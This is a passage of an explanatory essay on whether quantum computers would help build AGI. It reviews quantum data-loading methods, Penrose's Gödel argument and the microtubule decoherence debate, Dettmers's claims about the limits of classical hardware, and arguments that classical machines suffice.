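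Frontier labs have enough memory to store their training data. The text used to train Llama 3 would fit on two or three large hard drives. Labs are short of high-bandwidth memory, but a quantum computer that reads data 10,000 times more slowly than an A100 can't replace it. The method may suit particle colliders and telescopes better, since they produce more data than anyone can keep. Its results also cover only fairly simple kinds of learning, such as telling a positive review from a negative one, and don't extend to training a large language model.

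In *Practical Considerations for Processing Massive Classical Data via Quantum Oracle Sketching*, Markidis (2026) tried to adapt the method to existing machines. These generally can't accept new data during a calculation, so he prepared the circuits beforehand on a classical computer and tested them on matching DNA sequences. The matching worked with relatively few samples, but the circuits were still too long for any current device. Preparing them in advance also meant that the proof of a memory saving no longer directly applied.

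### AI is already helping quantum research

For now, AI systems running on classical chips are helping quantum computing more than quantum computers are helping AI. Spiropulu and Neven describe AlphaQubit, a Google neural network that identifies errors in a quantum computer more accurately than the best human-designed methods. In October 2026, according to Heffernan, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had spent 53 hours designing a circuit for one step in breaking the encryption that protects Bitcoin. The circuit used 17 times fewer operations than the smallest earlier design, but 12 per cent more qubits. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol found the main proof in the JPMorgan paper, and Chakrabarti and colleagues say they needed considerable effort to understand the proof.

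## Does human-level intelligence depend on quantum effects?

Quantum computers would do little to speed up the training of today's models, but an AGI project would still need one if human-level intelligence depended on quantum effects. People who believe it does usually mean one of four things, and only one of them directly implies that the project would need a quantum computer.

| Claim | If it were true, would AGI need a quantum computer? |
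|---|---|
| The brain uses quantum computation | Only if no classical method could do the same work fast enough |
| Human-level intelligence requires quantum computation | Yes |
| Consciousness requires quantum effects | Not if AGI means matching human performance |
| Classical hardware is physically too weak | Only if a quantum computer could escape the same limits |

Brains and transistors both obey quantum mechanics. The dispute is about whether some part of the brain maintains superpositions long enough to compute with them.

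### Penrose's argument from Gödel's theorem

The physicist Roger Penrose made the best-known case against AI on ordinary computers in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). He started from a theorem that Kurt Gödel proved in 1931, which applies to any consistent set of axioms and rules that covers basic arithmetic and that a computer could apply. For any such set, F, Gödel showed how to write a statement, G, that means in effect "F cannot prove G." If F proved G, then G would be false. So if F proves only truths, it cannot prove G, which makes G true.

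Penrose then supposed that F contains every method a human mathematician could use to establish a truth. The mathematician can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that G is true, but F cannot prove G, so F doesn't contain all her methods. Since every computer program that proves theorems corresponds to some F, Penrose concluded that no program can capture human mathematical understanding.

The standard objection, which the philosopher Hilary Putnam raised against an earlier version of the argument in 1960, is that the mathematician knows only that *if* F is consistent, G is true, and F can prove that conditional too. To know that G is true, she would have to know that F is consistent. If F describes her own brain, it may have billions of rules that she has never seen. Mathematicians are also sometimes wrong about the consistency of much simpler systems. Gottlob Frege spent years on a set of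 axioms for arithmetic, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell wrote to tell him that they led to a contradiction.

Penrose replied that mathematicians find and correct their mistakes, and that his argument concerns only the beliefs they would hold beyond doubt. But the philosopher David Chalmers pointed out in 1995 that assuming we know our own reasoning to be sound leads to a contradiction whether or not the mind is a computer. The contradiction that Penrose blames on the idea that the mind is a computer may therefore come from this assumption instead.

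Even if Penrose were right, the quantum computers that Google and IBM are building would not help a government build AGI. A classical computer can simulate them, however slowly, so each also corresponds to some F and has a G that it cannot prove. Penrose accepts this. He thinks the brain relies on undiscovered physics that no computer can simulate.

### Microtubules

Penrose looked for the missing physics in the collapse of superpositions. He proposed that a superposition of two arrangements of matter is unstable because each arrangement curves space and time slightly differently, and that it collapses by itself after roughly ħ/*E*. The symbol ħ is a constant of quantum physics, and *E* measures the gravitational difference between the arrangements. More matter means a larger *E* and a quicker collapse. He suggested that the outcome is neither random nor computable.

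Stuart Hameroff, an anaesthetist at the University of Arizona, suggested where this might happen. Microtubules are hollow tubes that help cells keep their shape, and their walls consist of 13 columns of a protein called tubulin. In the two men's model, orchestrated objective reduction, each tubulin molecule can be in a superposition of two shapes, and many molecules compute together until gravity collapses the superposition. *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules?* (Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszyński, 2002) gives a collapse time of half a second for a billion tubulin molecules, about as many as a thousand neurons would supply if a tenth of their tubulin took part.

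The superposition would have to survive in a warm, wet brain until then. Engineers cool qubits or isolate them in a vacuum, and the qubits still decohere.

### How long could a superposition last in the brain?

The physicist Max Tegmark calculated how long a neuron could stay in a superposition, both firing and resting at once. His paper, *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes* (1999), has framed the dispute ever since. When a neuron fires, about a million sodium ions cross its membrane, so a neuron in this superposition would have a million ions in two places at once, some ten nanometres apart. A single collision between an ion and a water molecule is enough to end the superposition, because the molecule's path afterwards depends on where the ion was. Tegmark found that, with so many ions and collisions, the superposition would last between 10^−20 and 10^−19 seconds. The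 neuron takes at least a million billion times longer to fire. Even if only one ion crossed the membrane, the superposition would last just 10^−14 seconds.

For microtubules, Tegmark considered a kink in the electrical polarisation that travels along the tube, and supposed that the kink was in two places at once. He got 10^−13 seconds. His formula, leaving out constants, is

τ ∝ *a*³√(*mkT*) / (*Ns*)

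where τ is the survival time, *a* the distance to the nearest disturbing ion, *m* the ion's mass, *kT* its thermal energy, *N* the number of charges in the superposition and *s* the distance between the two positions.

Hagan and colleagues agreed with Tegmark about firing neurons, which play no part in their model, but objected that he had tested the wrong model of microtubules. In theirs, the two states of a tubulin molecule differ by only about the width of an atomic nucleus, which makes *s* about ten million times smaller than Tegmark's 24 nanometres. That alone would raise the survival time to about a millionth of a second. With other corrections, such as accounting for how nearby charges cancel each other out, they got between 10^−5 and 10^−4 seconds. They also noticed that in Tegmark's formula superpositions last longer as the temperature rises, the opposite of what happens in the laboratory.

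But 10^−4 seconds is still too short for the model, which needs a tenth of a second. Hagan and colleagues suggest two ways to make the superposition last that long. A gel of the protein actin might order the water around the microtubules and so shield them, and the cell's energy supply might restore the superposition faster than its surroundings destroy it, somewhat as a laser works at room temperature. Both are proposals, not measurements. The tiny separation is also a problem, because two protein shapes that differ by the width of a nucleus are chemically almost identical, and it is hard to see how a neuron could respond to the difference.

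A later comparison, *Quantum Models of Mind*, estimated that a quantum state in a microtubule would last 10^−9 seconds if ions disturbed it and 10^−16 seconds if dipoles (molecules with a positive and a negative end) did.

| Process | Time in seconds |
|---|---|
| Neuron both firing and resting (Tegmark) | 10^−20 to 10^−19 |
| Superposition in a microtubule (Tegmark) | 10^−13 |
| Superposition in a microtubule (*Quantum Models of Mind*) | 10^−16 or 10^−9 |
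| Superposition in a microtubule (Hagan and colleagues) | 10^−5 to 10^−4 |
| The same with ordered water (Hagan and colleagues) | 10^−2 to 10^−1 |
| A neuron firing | 10^−4 to 10^−3 |
| Speech, thought and movement | 10^−2 to 1 |

Estimates of how long quantum coherence lasts in microtubules differ by a factor of up to a million billion, so no single figure deserves much trust. Still, only the most favourable assumptions make it last long enough to match the timescale of thought. *Nontrivial quantum effects in biology* (2007), a review from a sceptical physicist's point of view, accepts Tegmark's conclusion and calls large-scale coherence in the brain very implausible.

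Tegmark also argued against the idea of an undiscovered, better-protected process. If different patterns of firing go with different experiences, such a process could affect experience only by affecting neurons, which would then destroy its superposition. This is a good argument against a lasting quantum state of consciousness but a weaker one against quantum computation, because engineers isolate their qubits during a calculation and let ordinary electronics destroy the superposition at the end.

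Matthew Fisher, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, proposed a process of that kind in 2015. The nuclei of phosphorus atoms behave like tiny magnets and are disturbed by their surroundings far less than ions are. Fisher suggested that clusters of calcium phosphate could protect the quantum states of these nuclei for hours or longer and later influence when neurons fire. Other researchers have since calculated much shorter times, and nobody has shown that the clusters do this in a living brain.

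### What the experiments on microtubules have found

In 2023 Aarat Kalra and colleagues shone ultraviolet light on microtubules in a laboratory and found that the energy travelled about 6.6 nanometres through them, further than they had expected. Two anaesthetics shortened the distance. In 2024 Nathan Babcock, Philip Kurian and colleagues reported that tubulin gives off ultraviolet light more efficiently when it is assembled into microtubules. This is consistent with superradiance, a quantum effect in which many molecules emit light together.

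Both experiments used purified protein, and the effects ended within billionths of a second. Neither showed a microtubule storing a qubit or carrying out a calculation. Physicists have misread similar signals before. In 2007 a team reported surprisingly long-lived quantum coherence in a protein that bacteria use for photosynthesis, and many thought it helped the bacteria harvest light. Later work attributed most of the signal to ordinary molecular vibrations.

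In 2024, Sana Khan, Michael Wiest and colleagues gave rats epothilone B, a drug that stabilises microtubules, and found that the rats took about 69 seconds longer to lose consciousness under an anaesthetic gas. The researchers see this as support for the quantum model. The result does suggest that microtubules are involved in anaesthesia, but microtubules also carry supplies along neurons, so stabilising them could change how the brain works in several classical ways.

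The collapse that Penrose proposed can also be tested. The simplest version of the idea predicts that matter emits faint radiation as its superpositions collapse. In 2020 Sandro Donadi and colleagues looked for this radiation with a detector under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy and did not find it, which ruled that version out. Penrose's own version does not require this radiation, so the result does not rule it out, but no experiment supports it.

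### Consciousness and the unity of perception

To explain why perception is unified, the British philosopher David Pearce conjectures that each moment of experience is a quantum superposition of many neurons. The brain handles the colour, shape and movement of a ball in different places, yet a person sees one red ball rolling. Pearce thinks that separate classical neurons could not add up to one experience, just as a crowd of people does not add up to one mind. A superposition is different because it is a single physical state.

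Unlike Hameroff's theory, his doesn't require a quantum state to last. He accepts that decoherence would destroy each such state almost at once, and suggests that experience consists of a very rapid succession of them. He hopes physicists will one day look for traces of these states in neurons grown in a dish.

Pearce predicts that classical computers will never be conscious in any interesting way, and that they will never efficiently perform complex real-world tasks that depend on a unified view of the world. The second prediction is the one that would matter to an AGI project. As evidence that a unified view is useful, he points to people with simultanagnosia, a condition, usually caused by brain damage, in which a person can see only one object at a time.

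The patients show that combining information about several objects is useful, but not that the combining has to be quantum. A driverless car running on classical chips links the colour, shape and speed of whatever is in front of it well enough to brake for a cyclist. Pearce could answer that the car experiences nothing, and he may be right. But if the car can do the task without a unified experience, the task doesn't require one.

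Spiropulu and Neven describe a proposal, which one of them helped to write, that a moment of consciousness occurs whenever a quantum state enters a superposition of two or more configurations, and that a free choice can happen at that moment. They argue that classical physics leaves no room for free will, since its laws fix every event, and that a machine that tossed a digital coin would be no freer. These claims are not about human-level performance, since a system could do every job a person can do and satisfy the usual definition of AGI without being conscious or free.

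Spiropulu and Neven suggest linking a brain to a quantum computer without destroying either one's superpositions, to see whether the person's experience expands. As a step towards this, they want to try different isotopes of xenon, an anaesthetic gas, on fruit flies and small clumps of human brain tissue. The isotopes are chemically almost identical, but some have nuclei with spin, a quantum property that makes them slightly magnetic. They mention unpublished results in which some isotopes were stronger anaesthetics than others. In 2018 Na Li and colleagues reported that the isotopes without spin were stronger in mice. If other laboratories confirm this, it will be good evidence that a quantum property of a nucleus can affect consciousness. But spin might do so just by changing the speed of a chemical reaction, which would not make the brain a quantum computer.

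### Are classical computers too weak?

Tim Dettmers, a computer scientist known for methods that shrink AI models so that they run on cheaper hardware, has called AGI "physically impossible with classical computers". He made the claim in forum comments posted as tim_dettmers when he was a doctoral student. He said that the brain does not use quantum computing as far as he knew, and that its advantage is an enormous density of computation on about 20 watts. He argued that engineers can't match this in silicon because they can't build structures smaller than atoms, remove unlimited heat from a small area, or send signals faster than light. He expected better hardware to improve capability at most a hundredfold, with perhaps another ten- to hundredfold from networks designed to spread over more chips.

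He saw quantum computing as the only real way out, but doubted it would work. The outcome depended on how quickly the resources needed to correct errors grow with the size of the machine. If they grew exponentially, quantum computers would be useful for chemistry but not for AI. If they grew more slowly, quantum computers might overtake classical ones around 2035, although feeding them data quickly enough would still be hard. He expected that if AGI had not arrived by about 2037, it never would.

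His disagreement with the optimists was partly about the definition of AGI. He meant a system that makes no "silly" mistakes that a competent person would avoid. If AGI only had to solve problems better than people on average, he said, he would largely agree with a colleague's forecast that it was coming.

In his December 2025 essay *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, Dettmers makes the physical case again with different details. Memory now takes up most of a chip's area, because calculating now takes few resources compared with moving data to where the calculation happens. He thinks graphics chips stopped improving in performance per dollar around 2018, and that later gains came from tricks that can't be repeated, such as using 8-bit and then 4-bit numbers. He also argues that steady progress needs exponentially growing resources, which leaves "maybe one, maybe two more years of scaling".

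Dettmers defended this view in January 2026 on FirstMark's podcast *The End of GPU Scaling?* against Dan Fu, a researcher at the cloud company Together AI. Fu mainly replied that labs waste most of what their chips can do. Together AI, which has an interest in the answer because it sells computing power, says that leading training runs often achieve only about 20 per cent of the hardware's theoretical speed. Even perfect efficiency would then give only a fivefold gain, and the compute in frontier training runs has been growing by that much every year, so the gain would delay Dettmers's limit but not remove it.

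A stronger reply is to compare the brain with existing machines. Joseph Carlsmith, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, concluded in 2020 that 10^15 operations a second would more likely than not be enough to match what the brain does, given the right software. One H100 chip can do about that many. Dettmers's estimate, from a 2015 essay, was a million times higher, at about 10^21. Power figures for Colossus 2 suggest that the site has the equivalent of about 1.1 million H100s, so on paper it has reached even his number. Its chips spend much of their time waiting for data, and the site uses tens of millions of times as much power as a brain. But a government that could pay for the electricity would not need to match the brain's efficiency.

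Dettmers has since become very optimistic about what classical machines can do short of AGI. In *dlab Open Source Week* (2026), he writes that AI agents now finish research in days or weeks that used to take a year. He asked one, running on his laboratory's own hardware, to find and work on a new problem in bioinformatics, a field he knows little about. He reports that it produced four results in two hours, including a set of flaws in the data that researchers use to judge methods. It did not beat the best existing method. He can consistently believe that such agents are very useful and that AGI is out of reach, but his doubts now rest on fewer of the tasks that AGI would have to perform.

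### The case that classical hardware is enough

A classical computer can simulate any quantum computer, so a quantum computer's only possible advantage is speed. If the brain were a quantum computer, a classical machine could therefore reproduce its computation in principle, but perhaps too slowly to be practical. Simulating 300 perfect qubits by storing every amplitude would take more numbers than there are atoms in the observable universe. Most experts doubt that a much faster method exists for quantum computers in general, though nobody has proved that none does. If the brain ran a large quantum algorithm and nobody found a classical shortcut, simulating it on a classical computer would be infeasible.

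Human behaviour shows no sign that the brain runs a quantum algorithm. Spiropulu and Neven use factoring as their example of a task that AI will not master without a quantum computer, since a classical supercomputer would take trillions of years to factor a 2,048-bit number. People are terrible at factoring, and equally bad at predicting how the electrons in a molecule will behave, another task that suits quantum computers. They are good at recognising faces, learning languages and guessing what other people want, and no one has found a quantum algorithm with a large advantage at any of these. The brain may still have a small, specialised quantum process that helps with something else, but supporters of this idea have not yet said what that might be.

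An engineer also doesn't have to copy a biological mechanism to get the same result. European robins may sense the Earth's magnetic field through a quantum effect in a protein in their eyes, but a sailor can find north with a magnetised needle. Similarly, a classical machine could match human judgement even if the brain did use quantum computation, unless the brain's method had an overwhelming advantage over every classical one.

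In *My Current Thoughts on the AI Strategic Landscape*, a researcher at the forecasting group AI Impacts says he is sympathetic to quantum theories of the mind, though he finds none of them satisfying or well supported. He argues that neurons, unlike the bits in a computer, are not protected from microscopic noise, so a tiny fluctuation can grow until it changes what a person does. He doubts that a deterministic program with a random number generator could imitate this, and researchers have not managed to emulate even a worm with 302 neurons. If he is right, nobody will be able to copy a particular person's brain onto a classical computer. But AGI doesn't require such a copy, and he considers it more plausible than brain emulation, though still extremely difficult and perhaps impossible.

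Finally, classical systems keep reaching human level at tasks that sceptics thought only people could do. Penrose used mathematical understanding as his test case, and a language model has since found the main proof in JPMorgan's paper on quantum algorithms. This doesn't refute his argument, since there could still be a Gödel statement that the model can't prove. In 2017 the Penrose Institute published a chess position that good players can see is a draw but that leading programs scored as winning for Black. The programs misjudged it because of how they counted pieces, which programmers could fix without quantum hardware.

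Each such success shows only that one more task does not need a quantum computer. Some remaining task still might, and people disagree about how much remains to be done before AGI. R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* (2026) quotes Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, who says he is "70 to 80% there". Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, says that AGI has already arrived, but by that he means an agent that could create a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. He gives 100,000 such agents no chance of building another Nvidia. Both men's companies sell AI or the chips that run it. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thinks that language models are deeply flawed imitators and that AGI is not close.

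This disagreement does little to support the quantum claim, though. Marcus wants to combine neural networks with explicit rules and symbols, and both his design and LeCun's would run on classical chips. If language models stopped improving, most of their critics would recommend different software.

### What would revive the quantum claim

The most direct evidence that human-level intelligence depends on quantum effects would be a task that people do easily and that has a fast quantum algorithm but no fast classical one. Computer scientists can rarely prove that no fast classical algorithm exists, and Ewin Tang found one for a recommendation problem where quantum computers had seemed to have a large advantage. The case would therefore probably rest on many years of failed attempts to find a fast classical algorithm. It would be much stronger if a system with a quantum computer then succeeded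 at the task after far larger classical systems had failed.

To show that human-level intelligence depends on quantum effects, researchers would need to find superpositions that last for milliseconds in living neurons and show that the neurons use them to process information. A flash of ultraviolet light in purified protein falls well short of that. One test would be to disturb the superpositions without changing the brain's ordinary chemistry, perhaps by swapping isotopes, and see whether the animal became worse at a particular task. If it did, engineers would know what the quantum process was for and could look for a classical substitute. An AGI project would have a good reason to wait for a quantum computer only if they failed to find one.
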